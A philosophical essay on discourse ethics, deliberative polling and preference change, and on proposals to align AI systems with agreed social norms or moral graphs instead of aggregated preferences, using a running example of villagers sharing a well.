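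The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, with one possible exception, neither Habermas's critics nor his followers think the derivation works. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib proposes dropping (U) and defending (D) with openly moral premises, which she calls universal respect and egalitarian reciprocity. This seems the most honest repair, but it means argument can't create a morality among people who have none, because they must respect one another before they start.

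Habermas kept adding premises and eventually presented (U) as the hypothesis that best explains the moral point of view. Some of the premises come from his theory of how societies modernise. The philosopher Amy Allen objects that this theory treats European modernity as more advanced than other ways of life, which makes it an awkward basis for a principle meant to bind everyone. Heath (2014), in *Rebooting Discourse Ethics*, adds that Habermas's later work separates moral argument from the analysis of speech and so undercuts his early case for (U).

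Even a successful derivation might seem to bind people only while they are arguing, so Joan could keep quiet and go down to the cellar. Apel replies that only argument can settle a disputed claim about validity, even in the cellar. He distinguishes a norm's validity from a person's decision to follow it, so Joan's silence doesn't show that the limit is invalid. He seems right about that, but his reply still doesn't give people a reason to care about validity.

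### Why not work it out alone?

Immanuel Kant thought that one person could test a norm by asking whether she could will everyone to act on it. John Rawls has people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. Thomas McCarthy, in his introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), notes that one person can carry out this procedure too. Habermas instead requires a real discussion in which each person tries to take up everyone else's point of view.

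The water rules show what someone reasoning alone can miss. If a villager didn't know which household she would belong to, she might well choose rule B, because it gives the worst-off person six litres, while rule A gives four. She would find the mixed rule only if she knew about the floors, and in a meeting somebody who scrubs floors can tell her about them.

There is also a more philosophical reason for real discussion. Habermas (1998) writes that moral commands lose their religious and metaphysical foundation once the God's-eye view has lost its authority. If nobody can see everyone's interests, the people who have those interests need to speak for themselves. In AI research, *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) notes that the moral dilemmas it uses to test language models call for general reasoning rather than justification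 to the people affected.

Critics doubt that the difference is fundamental. The philosopher Christopher McMahon says (U) could mean either that everyone reaches the same judgement independently or that they make a single judgement together. He thinks the second reading is incoherent, because if each villager waits for the others before making up her mind, none of them has a reason to judge. On that reading, the norm would also stop being valid as soon as anyone broke it, so nobody could criticise the offender.

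The other reading avoids these problems and still gives discussion a large role, since people can judge for themselves after hearing from their neighbours. But discussion then provides evidence that a norm is valid rather than making it valid. A sufficiently well-informed person could, in principle, reach the right answer alone.

Many of those affected can't come to the meeting. The villagers' grandchildren will live with whatever water is left in the well, and the goats will go thirsty if rule C loses. Alexy's first rule admits only those who can speak and act. Habermas allows participants to speak for those who can't take part by imagining themselves in their position, which he calls "advocatory" discourse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this almost erases his contrast with Kant, because two people imagining everyone's interests are hardly better placed than one.

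The objection goes a little too far for the villagers who can attend, since they can correct anyone who misdescribes their needs. But it is sound for infants, goats and the unborn, because an advocate may get their interests wrong and they will never be able to say so.

### Holdouts and the powerful

A hundred households seldom agree on anything, and (U) seems to let one stubborn household block every rule. Habermas can answer that (U) concerns what people could accept in a fair argument, so a household that refuses out of spite doesn't make a norm invalid. Apel similarly treats full agreement as an ideal that people can approach but never reach. But somebody then has to decide which refusals rest on good reasons, and the 99 households would be tempted to judge the barred family unreasonable.

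Habermas also limited the questions on which people need to agree. He came to separate moral questions, about what is equally in everyone's interest, from ethical questions, about what makes a good life for a person or a community. People can disagree about the good life as long as they stay within moral limits. Where their interests can't be reconciled, they may have to compromise.

This makes agreement more likely, but several critics, including Benhabib and Hilary Putnam, argue that he can't separate the two kinds of question. The dispute over goats, for example, is about both fair shares of water and whether the village wants to go on keeping animals.

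Power is a problem even when everyone wants to agree. Habermas's early work describes the coffee houses and literary societies of eighteenth-century Europe, where private citizens debated government actions. In theory, any literate person could join regardless of rank, but nearly all the participants were educated men with property. Habermas later acknowledged this, though critics say he paid too little attention to how far this public depended on excluding women and workers.

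The rules of argument give critics a standard for condemning such exclusions. But someone has to enforce them, and Apel accepts that free argument needs the support of power. A state has to protect freedom of speech, and a meeting needs someone to chair it. He warns that people who try to replace all authority with permanent discussion will end up with a charismatic leader and then a dictatorship. At the well, somebody has to stop the richest household from shouting the others down, and the meeting must be able to question whoever does this.

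The hardest case is an adaptive preference, such as that of a barred family that has come to accept the ban. Habermas's third rule covers internal coercion too, so the family's agreement would not count if fear or habitual deference had produced it. The others would still have to tell deference from conviction. Argument helps to some extent, because they can ask the family why it accepts the ban, and a reply such as "This is our place" does little to justify it.

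### Norms without the theory of speech

The philosopher Joseph Heath is sympathetic to Habermas but thinks he expects his theory of language to prove more than it can. Habermas wants it to show that people who understand a claim about what is right must already know what kinds of reason would justify it. He adapted this idea from the British philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought that to understand a sentence is to know when someone may assert it.

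Dummett's theory is meant to explain how people understand sentences they have never heard before. They know the words and the rules for combining them, so they can work out when the sentence would be assertible. Habermas extended the theory to requests, promises and orders. Heath objects that the force of an utterance, such as whether it is a warning or an order, isn't built up from smaller parts. He suggests that understanding may depend on only one of the three claims, truth. This is plausible, because a child from the barred family can understand "You may not drink here" without accepting it or knowing of any reason for it.

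If Heath is right, people can't acquire obligations just by understanding one another. In *Communicative Action and Rational Choice*, Heath (2001) therefore looks for the source of social order in a theory of action instead of a theory of speech. His theory treats norm-governed action as a distinct type of rational action. A household that stops at 20 litres because that is the rule can be acting rationally without calculating the consequences of its restraint. This gives the acceptance of norms a role that it lacks in models of pure self-interest, but the theory, like Bicchieri's sensitivity to norms, may assume what it needs to explain.

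Heath keeps Habermas's opposition to the view that all rationality consists of choosing means to ends, and takes it further. Habermas had argued that this kind of reasoning can't account for successful communication. According to *Can Strategic Reasoning Alone Account for the Formation of Social Norms?*, a response to the book, Heath argues that it can't even account for how one person acts successfully alone.

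But he rejects Habermas's attempt to govern moral argument by a universalization principle (U). Without (U), the villagers can still follow norms, challenge them and demand reasons. They may well come to agree, but they have no formula for certifying the result as valid.

### What is left for preferences to do

In McCarthy's account, Habermas accepts that rational choice theory is useful for working out how people can get what they want when they take their preferences as given. Questions of justice are different because people's needs and interests are also open to discussion and may change during it.

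Suppose a small household says it needs 20 litres of water. A neighbour asks why and learns that six litres are for rinsing the yard. The household might agree to rinse the yard with water from the muddy stream, and find that it can manage on the 14 litres it would get under the mixed rule. Or it might persuade the neighbour that the six litres matter, because the stream water makes a grandmother ill. In both cases the household has to defend its preference as a claim, and either side could change its mind.

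Preferences still matter on this view, because nobody can apply (U) without knowing how a rule would affect each person's interests. A survey of all 100 households would be a sensible way to begin. But a ranking leaves out people's reasons, so their neighbours can't respond to them, and it doesn't show whether someone would keep the same ranking after hearing what the others had to say. Experiments can test how often real discussions change people's minds.

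Discourse ethics also offers a way to judge an AI assistant that changes what people want. A household can reconsider freely if the assistant tells it how fast the well refills and answers its questions. But the rules of argument forbid the assistant from pressuring the household until it gives up asking for more water.

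## Does discussion change preferences and sustain norms in practice?

Discourse ethics relies on people changing what they will accept after hearing one another's reasons. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986), Jon Elster largely sympathised with this idea but doubted that it would work as smoothly as its supporters hoped.

Elster contrasts two views of politics. In the first, politics works like a market, where people arrive with preferences and vote in private, and a rule combines their votes. In the second, it is a forum, where people argue in public and may change their preferences. The market view suits shopping, because someone who prefers tea to coffee affects only herself. But a household that votes for equal shares of water is also deciding what its neighbours get, so they can reasonably object to its preference. Elster adds that voting on given preferences might stop neighbours from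 dumping rubbish in each other's backyards, but it won't stop them from leaving it for future generations.

Elster's argument that public discussion makes people less selfish has two premises. The first is that people arguing in public have to appeal to the common good, even if they don't care about it. A household can't defend a rule to the village just by saying that the rule gives it more water. The second premise, a psychological one, is that people who keep praising the common good will eventually come to care about it. One explanation is that they adjust their wants to escape the discomfort of saying one thing and wanting another. Elster is wary of this explanation because someone who changes for that reason hasn't been moved by an argument.

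### Elster's doubts

Discussions have to end, and urgent matters often allow the least time for them. Since people will seldom all agree by then, they still need to vote, and Elster concludes that discussion can only supplement aggregating preferences. He also expects participants to come disproportionately from the privileged part of the population, and some to take part because they want power.

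Persuading only some people can be worse than persuading none. Suppose a meeting persuades 50 of the 100 households to keep to 20 litres a day, while the other 50 go on drawing 30. Together they draw 2,500 litres a day from a well that refills by 2,000, so the well still runs dry, and the persuaded households have gone short without saving it.

Elster is also suspicious of unanimity. He would trust a decision more if a minority had voted against it, because people drift towards whatever the majority seems to think. A secret ballot doesn't help, because he worries that conformity changes people's real preferences. Everyone in the majority could be a conformist who would have broken away if anyone else had.

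Elster's most interesting doubt concerns private motives. There are usually several ways to serve the common good, and each gives some group an extra benefit. At the well, large households can argue sincerely from their children's needs and small ones from their floors, and each side may come to believe the argument that favours it. Elster calls this wishful thinking rather than lying, and a rule against selfish arguments can't prevent it.

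### What happens in a deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin and his colleagues developed Deliberative Polling to study discussion under good conditions. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. Over a weekend, the participants discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, question opposing experts, and then answer the original survey again. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus, and their answers are confidential.

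People do change their minds. List, Luskin and colleagues analysed nine of these polls, covering 13 issues, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). On eight of the issues, the option that would win every head-to-head vote changed over the weekend. For example, before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, 343 people discussed who should be head of state. The number whose first choice was a directly elected president fell from 170 to 67, while the number who wanted parliament to appoint the president rose from 69 to 209.

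A harder test is whether discussion works between people who dislike each other's politics. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues describe "America in One Room", which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. In groups of about 13, the voters discussed 47 proposals on the economy, immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group of 844 people answered much the same questions without briefings or discussions.

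Republicans and Democrats had started far apart on 26 of the proposals. At least 15% of each party had taken the most extreme position, at opposite ends of the scale, and most of each party had leaned toward its own end. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, report that the parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26. Some changes were around 40 percentage points, for Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals and for Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans.

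People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one next time, even without discussion. This probably explains little of the narrowing, because it would have affected the control group too, and that group's answers hardly changed.

The published counts vary. Stanford News (2021) reported that the parties moved closer on 22 proposals, 19 of them significantly, while an essay by the organisers, Persuasion's *Deliberation can save democracy*, claims significant movement on all 26. How polarization is defined may explain some of the difference, because the 2021 article also counts parties as less polarized if they end up on the same side of a question, even if the distance between them hasn't shrunk. The figure of 20 seems the safest, but the direction of change is the same in every count.

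### After the weekend

Fishkin and colleagues found that ten months later participants had moved a good way back towards their original positions, and the remaining change appeared to vanish when compared with the control group. They argue that this hardly matters if the purpose is consultation, since a government wants to know what people think when the arguments are fresh. That is a fair defence of the polls, but it doesn't help much with norms, because a norm such as a limit on drawing water has to last beyond the meeting that adopted it.

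The pattern was different for voting. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump was 28.2 percentage points among participants and 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this lasting difference to the political engagement they think the weekend stimulated. According to the essay in Persuasion, participants voted overwhelmingly in line with their policy preferences after the discussion, and a later event on climate and energy had a similar effect.

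This is hard to reconcile with the return to earlier policy views. The researchers didn't repeat the policy questions in October, so nobody knows whether the participants' views had shifted again by then. The comparison also assumes that people willing to spend a weekend on politics were otherwise like those who only filled in questionnaires. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* may provide more evidence. It uses two follow-up surveys to study more than 400 young people who took part in a similar event in July 2024.

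### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Discussion can also make a group's preferences easier to combine without bringing people closer to agreement. In the earlier example of the village whose majority votes formed a cycle, 34 of the 100 households ranked the rationing rules A, B, C, another 33 ranked them B, C, A, and the last 33 ranked them C, A, B.

Suppose a meeting leads everyone to see the dispute as being about how much a household's share of water should depend on how many people and goats it has. Rule A counts neither, B counts only people, and C counts both, so B now falls between A and C. The 33 households that like C best want to count as many people and animals as possible, so on reflection they prefer B to A, and their ranking becomes C, B, A.

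No household has changed its first choice, but the cycle has gone. B now beats A by 66 to 34 and C by 67 to 33. Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked, meaning that everyone has a favourite position on a shared line and likes other options less the further they are from it in either direction. In the 1940s Duncan Black proved that, with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite on such a line wins every head-to-head vote. Arrow's theorem then no longer applies to majority voting, because the theorem assumes that a voting method must work for every possible set of rankings.

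List and colleagues call agreement on the line "meta-agreement". They use energy policy to illustrate how it might develop. People first notice that the choice is between cheap and clean energy. They then learn that coal is cheap and dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Finally, each person decides where on that line she wants to be. Someone who cares most about the environment ranks wind first, gas second and coal last.

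To test whether this happens, they calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line. In the circular village this share is 67%, and with three options and no ties it can never fall below two-thirds. It rises to 100% once the 33 households change their ranking. The table shows the average change in this share during the polls, in percentage points. The last two columns leave out three issues that had too few factual questions to measure people's knowledge.

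| Issues | All participants | Those who knew more at the end | Those who knew less at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little public attention before (Texas electricity policies, tax sharing around New Haven) | +14.1 | +20.9 | +13.3 |
| Some attention (goals for Texas electricity) | +11.6 | +13.0 | +10.3 |
| A lot of attention (the Australian republic, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport) | −0.6 | +8.1 | −10.6 |

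Across all 13 issues, the share rose by 10 points on average as participants became clearer about what divided them. The rise doesn't come from growing agreement, since List and colleagues found that agreement on a first choice increased on only four issues and fell slightly on average.

The effect seems to come from the discussion itself. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and half discussed tax sharing first. Each group moved towards a shared line on tax sharing mostly or entirely during the part of the weekend when it discussed that issue.

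It is less certain that learning was responsible. List and colleagues treat people who knew a lot at the end as having learned and thought the most, but some of these people may have arrived well informed. The results do count against the suspicion that participants were only copying rankings from politicians they liked, since copying would require little knowledge of the issue.

The benefit also has limits. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, notes that voting cycles appear to be rare even without discussion. For some questions, the options can't be ordered along a single line, though weaker kinds of structure can also prevent cycles. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, found that discussion can even help create incoherent group preferences. In their computer simulations, this tended to happen when people were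 strongly biased towards their own opinions.

A shared line makes B a natural compromise for the village, though the 34 households that prefer A still have to be willing to accept B.

### Like-minded groups and loud voices

Elster worried that people might reason worse together than apart. When people think separately, their errors may partly cancel out, but a group can push everyone into the same error. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described one form of this, group polarization, in which a group takes a more extreme position after discussion than its members held before. For example, a mildly conservative group may become strongly conservative.

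List points out that researchers have seen polarization especially in groups whose members already agree. Deliberative polls mix people at random, so someone is usually there to object. He also cites an experiment by Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) suggesting that even like-minded groups needn't polarize if the conditions for discussion are good enough.

We should worry about discussion among the 99 households that bar the despised family from the well. If they discuss the ban without the family, each may hear several new arguments for it and none against. They could leave more convinced, and more inclined to scold anyone who offers the family a bucket. Including the family in the discussion would be fairer and would reduce this risk, though one family among 99 hostile households might not dare to say much.

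Deliberative polls offer little evidence about what happens when some participants dominate a discussion, because their organisers work hard to prevent it. Moderators try to make sure that everybody takes part and nobody dominates. The results therefore show what discussion can do when someone protects the quieter members. An ordinary village meeting may have no moderator to stop a landlord from dominating.

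Even with equal turns, the order of conversations can matter. In *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy*, Perote-Peña and Piggins (2013) assume that one ranking of the options is correct and study when discussion followed by a vote leads a group to the best option. They find that someone may have to specify who talks to whom, and about what. As List explains, people in this model can be persuaded only by those whose views are already fairly close to their own. A small household might listen to a neighbour who favours a mixed rule but ignore one who wants to count goats.

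Conformity is also difficult to rule out. Fishkin and colleagues say that confidential questionnaires free people from pressure to go along with the crowd, but Elster's conformists would give the same answers in private. The nine earlier polls are some evidence against conformity, since people who were copying each other should have agreed more afterwards, and mostly they didn't. "America in One Room" is more ambiguous. Its partisans moved closer together and later drifted apart again, which is also what would happen if they had adapted to a mixed group for a weekend and then readapted to their friends at home.

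### Would people keep to what they agreed?

People can change their answers on a questionnaire without giving anything up, but keeping to 20 litres means each household goes without the ten more it would still like. Rational choice theorists have traditionally held that "talk is cheap", a phrase Landwehr quotes, because lying is no harder than telling the truth.

In laboratory games like East and West's well game, people who can talk beforehand usually cooperate more, even when nobody can enforce what they say. Yet talking doesn't change the payoffs. If East and West meet only once and care only about their own water, East still gains 2 by overdrawing when West holds back and 1 when West doesn't.

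Better information could explain this if the players already give some weight to the norm. With Bicchieri's formula and a sensitivity *k* of 1, East will keep to the limit if it thinks West is at least 80% likely to do so. Suppose talking raises East's estimate from 60% to 90%. East then switches from overdrawing to restraint, although its preferences haven't changed.

Promises could work without such confidence. If breaking its word would lower East's payoff by more than 2 through guilt or shame, East does better by keeping to the limit whatever West does. Again, the conversation needn't have changed East's preferences. East may have disliked breaking promises all along, and simply made one during the conversation. Landwehr suggests that outside pressure would also help, because when people argue for something in public, others judge their conduct by what they said, even if they were only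 pretending.

Talking may instead lead East and West to see themselves as a group. Suppose East comes to count West's result as well as its own, with weight *w*. When West keeps to the limit, East gets 3 + 3*w* by doing the same and 5 by overdrawing, since overdrawing leaves West with 0. East will therefore keep to the limit if *w* is at least 2/3, which is also enough when West overdraws. If *w* was 0 before the conversation, East now has a new preference.

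Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If players only need to understand the payoffs, a printed explanation of the game should work as well as a conversation. If promises produce the restraint, it should disappear when an experimenter forbids promises or pairs East with somebody it has promised nothing. If the cause is a sense of belonging, restraint should extend to a group member who sat through the discussion in silence, but probably not to a stranger. In the village, a stronger sense of "we" among the 99 households might even harm the barred family.

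The deliberative polls come closest to this problem through their effect on political engagement. Following public affairs is a bit like sparing the well. As Fishkin and colleagues explain, one opinion among millions is so unlikely to make a difference that people have little incentive to become informed, though everyone might be better off if they all did. If a weekend's discussion left participants more engaged a year later, it helped them contribute to something they had little self-interested reason to support, but that doesn't show they had come to regard it as a duty.

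### New beliefs or new values?

A theorist who takes preferences as given can explain much of this evidence, because what people want from a policy depends on what they think it will do. In the earlier polls that asked enough factual questions to measure learning, participants' average score on those questions rose by about 22 points out of 100. An Australian who wanted an independent head of state might have switched from preferring an elected president to preferring an appointed one after learning how each would work, without changing her view of what a head of state is for.

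However, Fishkin and colleagues report that when researchers tested the parts of a deliberative poll separately, people who received only the briefing information changed their opinions little or not at all. The theorist can answer that conversation supplies facts that a briefing leaves out, especially about other people. Stanford News describes attitudes shifting at "America in One Room" as participants learned how a proposal would affect others personally. Someone who already cared about immigrants but had never pictured what a deportation does to a family could change her ranking after hearing about one.

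Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, has a different explanation, that people developed empathy. If he means that they came to care about people they hadn't cared about before, their values changed. The participants also felt much less hostile to the other party afterwards. But they may have disliked its supporters because of false beliefs about them, and a survey that records only warmer feelings can't show whether participants corrected those beliefs or began to care more about the supporters.

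The move towards a shared line is harder to classify. Landwehr draws on psychological research suggesting that people struggle to trade off conflicting considerations such as price and quality, and that they first look for a reason to treat one consideration as the relevant one, then compare the options by it. A household that starts to judge the water rules by the number of mouths has decided which consideration is relevant, perhaps without learning any new fact about A, B or C. A theorist could still say that the household had always cared about mouths and had only just noticed, but this begins to resemble Stigler and Becker's explanation of music lovers, which nobody could check.

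Perote-Peña and Piggins avoid the distinction between beliefs and values by treating a ranking as a set of beliefs about which options really are better. People then revise their rankings as they revise other beliefs, when they get new information, notice an inconsistency, or hear a persuasive argument. Even a complete moral conversion then counts as a change of belief. That may be right if there are moral truths to discover, but if the model can describe any change this way, it can't show whether people's values stayed fixed.

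Landwehr prefers to describe preferences as more or less stable, with more abstract ones harder to change through discussion. Some preferences must survive a discussion for people to judge whether it did them any good. The return to old opinions after "America in One Room" fits this view reasonably well. A weekend of discussion changed what people thought about particular proposals, but whatever lay behind those opinions seems to have stayed much the same.

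To show that discussion had changed what someone values, researchers would need to hold her beliefs constant and see whether she would give something up for the new value. Joan already knew how fast the well refills, what her neighbours expected and that nobody would ever find the pipe. If she had been using it every night and stopped after a meeting where she learned no new facts and made no promises, that would be hard to explain by a change in her beliefs alone. A deliberative poll can't detect a change like Joan's, because participants don't have to give anything up when they revise their answers.

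## Can AI systems be trained on agreed norms instead of preferences?

Suppose all 100 households at the village meeting accept the mixed rule, which gives each household five litres of water a day and divides the rest equally per person. They then ask a developer for an AI adviser to tell each household how much water it may draw.

The developer already has comparisons the households made before the meeting, when rule B, equal shares per person, won the Borda count. An adviser trained on those would tell a two-person household to draw 12 litres, although the village has agreed on 14. New comparisons might not help, because the households still want more water. If the developer asks each household which answer it would like best, the small ones can still choose 20 litres and the large ones 30.

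The developer could instead train the adviser on the rule, by asking people which answers follow it. If a couple has a baby, the adviser can calculate that their share rises to about 18 litres, even though nobody has compared answers for a household of three.

A written rule can also fail. A family of five might register as two households to claim another five litres. The adviser would have to allow this unless it also had information that the five litres were meant for scrubbing a floor and that the family still had only one floor to scrub.

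### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who set out the four theses of the preference-based approach, propose that an AI system should instead aim to follow standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. For example, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant.

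They suggest that a good assistant remembers that it may not know what its user wants. It leaves hard choices to her without pretending to know which option is best, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm other people. The assistant would still learn its user's preferences, such as that Joan likes short answers and an early reminder to go to the well, but those preferences wouldn't determine whether it should help her use the secret pipe.

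Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their proposal contractualist, because the standards get their authority from agreement. They have practical and moral grounds for it.

There are practical reasons to train AI systems on agreed norms instead of preferences. Companies have little reason to build an AI that impartially satisfies all of humanity's preferences, and such a system would concentrate enormous power. But self-interested companies and users can gain from shared standards, as drivers gain from traffic rules. Following a limited set of constraints also takes less computation than inferring and combining everyone's preferences. And people can debate general standards without settling every detail of how a developer trains a system.

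The moral case for agreed norms is that a fair agreement can give a standard authority even though people are unlikely ever to agree on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. One view of fairness, close to Gauthier's, requires only that everyone gains from a fair starting position. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead favour a test from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, under which the standard must be justifiable to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

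The practical and moral grounds can conflict. If 99 households agree to bar one family from the well, their rule is stable, easy to state and good for everyone who made it. The practical grounds give the households little reason to change it, but the family could reasonably reject it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the practical benefits as the main ones, but the family's objection depends on the moral grounds.

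### When people don't agree

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the risk of disagreement is less serious than it looks. Developers could use standards that people would have agreed to if they had negotiated, perhaps by simulating the negotiation. Where an AI system hardly affects anyone but its user, people who disagree can each use their own standards.

When a system does seriously affect others, they accept that disagreement could lead to conflict or exploitation, but hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. They argue that aggregating preferences is worse in this respect, because people would have to agree on how to weigh and compare everyone's preferences, unless a few people made that decision for all of humanity.

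The comparison with aggregation seems fair, since the village could not add up its households' utilities without first choosing weights. The other answers don't help much at the well, where any water one household takes leaves less for the others. A household might also ask why it should be bound by an agreement it never made. The developer would have to reply that the terms are reasonable, but then the terms would be justified mostly by their reasonableness rather than by the agreement.

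### Principles that people can accept

Gabriel (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people with very different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true moral principles.

Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop a related view in *A Matter of Principle?* by criticising two popular proposals for AI alignment, which are to align AI with human intentions and to make it helpful, honest and harmless. They think both proposals give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and too little weight to the need for justification.

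The standard answers leave open what Joan's neighbours can claim from her. Explaining how to use her pipe would be helpful to Joan, perfectly honest and almost harmless. The adviser can refuse only with a view about those claims, and the agreed limit provides one.

Gabriel and Keeling propose that AI systems should follow principles produced by fair processes. They think such principles meet a standard of public justification, which in political philosophy usually means that people with different moral views could accept the reasons for them. They also expect these principles to vary with context.

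*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the process as fair social deliberation whose results people actively endorse. It also allows for some variation with local customs. That allowance needs care because local customs can be unjust, as the ban on the despised family is.

The two contractualist proposals are similar, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues rely heavily on what self-interested parties stand to gain, while Gabriel and Keeling start from what an AI's developers owe to the people it affects. Gabriel and Keeling's approach therefore gives the barred family a more direct objection, that nobody has offered it a reason it could accept. Their approach also has the same problem as Habermas's, since somebody has to decide which refusals are reasonable.

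### Recording the reasons

For the family that registers as two households, the adviser needed to know what the extra five litres were for. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems need this kind of information in general, because preferences capture "the what of a choice, not the why". If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another ranks them the other way round, the rankings alone make this look like a difference in taste. They leave out that the first group is worried about the search for truth and the second about human dignity, so nobody can use them to look for a position that addresses both worries.

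The "stack" in the title consists of the layers between a person and the economy. For example, someone may want meaningful connection with friends, which a social media platform records as engagement, its owner as daily active users, and the market as quarterly revenue. Edelman and colleagues think each layer loses information about what the person wanted, so they want to align companies, markets and governments alongside AI systems.

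Writing values down as text doesn't satisfy them either. Suppose a developer tells a model to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. All three are helpful in some sense, and the instruction leaves unclear how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty. Written values can also include slogans, which may show which side someone is on without showing what she cares about.

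Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which limit what can count as a value or norm without prescribing which ones people should hold. A model might exclude anything that is only a means to something else, or require a norm to be based on a real community's practice. It might test whether a value remains useful from many people's points of view, or accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission.

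This diagnosis is reasonable, but Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy, thick models, is still mostly theoretical and has few implementations. Their most detailed example is a method three of them developed earlier.

### Building a moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried the method on 500 Americans who were representative in age, sex and political affiliation. They define values as criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely means to an end. For example, someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper talk, but only the intimacy counts as a value.

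The method, called moral graph elicitation, works as follows:

1. Each participant picks one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and the third asks what weapons the rioters used on January 6.
2. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asks the participant what the reply should take into account. If she answers with a slogan, it asks what she paid attention to when she faced a similar choice, or what someone she admires would pay attention to.
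3. The chatbot turns her answers into a "values card", which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. She can edit the card until she is satisfied with it.
4. After the researchers' system has merged duplicate cards, GPT-4 writes stories about fictional people who move from one card's value to another's in a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser.
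5. If a majority says yes, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the new one for that context. The cards and arrows make up the moral graph.
6. An algorithm called PageRank, originally designed for ranking web pages, picks the winning values for each context.

Here, one value is "wiser" than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. For example, a villager who used to consider only whether people can keep their floors clean might start to consider what everyone needs to stay healthy. That includes drinking water as well as clean floors, so she can stop treating floors as a separate concern.

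PageRank gives a value a higher score when arrows reach it from other high-scoring values. Suppose some villagers judge "health" wiser than "clean floors", and others judge "health for everyone who lives here" wiser than "health". The arrow from "clean floors" to "health" then also raises the score of "health for everyone who lives here", even if nobody compared that value with "clean floors" directly.

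The process took a typical participant 15 minutes, and 97% of participants ended up with a card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't won. On the abortion question, Klingefjord and colleagues tracked a value called "Informed Autonomy", which came from a woman who had considered having an abortion. As more people took part, the value rose to the top of the PageRank results but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

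These results are encouraging for a 15-minute exercise on divisive questions, but they show that participants accepted the process, not that its output is valid. The votes are also hard to interpret because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the method open to the model's biases. Researchers could test how much the stories matter by showing other participants the same two cards with a story that runs in the opposite direction.

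When participants saw cards written for their own question mixed with cards written for the other two, they endorsed both kinds at similar rates (38.2% and 38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that values carry over to new situations. But the rates would also be similar if the cards were broad enough to suit almost any question, which is their criticism of written constitutions for AI.

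The graph leaves out conflicts that no third value can balance, which happened about 4% of the time. The AI model has to use its own discretion in those cases, which may be the ones where people most need a shared norm.

A moral graph is also not a set of social norms, and Klingefjord and colleagues themselves distinguish values from norms. A card describes what a chatbot should pay attention to. A majority may judge the card wise without anyone thinking that people owe it to one another to act on it. The villagers at the well, for example, would still need to agree on a number of litres.

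### Is an agreement just a preference about rules?

A defender of preferences can accept all these proposals and say that none of them moves beyond preferences. A household that agrees to the mixed rule ranks a village that follows it above a village with no agreed rule. That ranking is a preference whatever the household's reason for it, much like Arrow's values about values.

The critics' own examples support this defence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users would enjoy an AI that can reproduce copyrighted stories, and suggest giving the copyright holders a veto. They say developers could justify the veto as respecting the owners' claims, or simply as "a policy that everyone would reflectively prefer". The moral graph looks even more like preference aggregation. Participants compare two options, a majority decides each comparison, and an algorithm combines the results. On this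 view, the researchers are still aggregating preferences but asking people better questions.

The defender is right about the form of the data. The usual reply is that endorsing a rule differs from liking it, because an endorsement depends on reasons and can be mistaken. Suppose the households gave each home five litres because they believed every floor takes the same amount of water to scrub, then discovered that a household of five brings in far more mud than a household of two. They would probably say they had been wrong about the rule, and a neighbour who had pointed this out at the meeting would have been right. By contrast, someone who switches from tea to coffee has no reason to think she was wrong to like tea.

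Preferences can rest on mistakes too, as Landwehr's shopper found when she learned about frozen vegetables. The defender can ask the adviser to serve the preferences people would have if they were well informed and free from distortions such as addiction. Philosophers call these "laundered" preferences. Edelman and colleagues answer that somebody then has to decide what counts as full information or a distortion, and that the preferences themselves don't determine this. The defender could ask people which corrections they prefer, but those preferences might need laundering as well.

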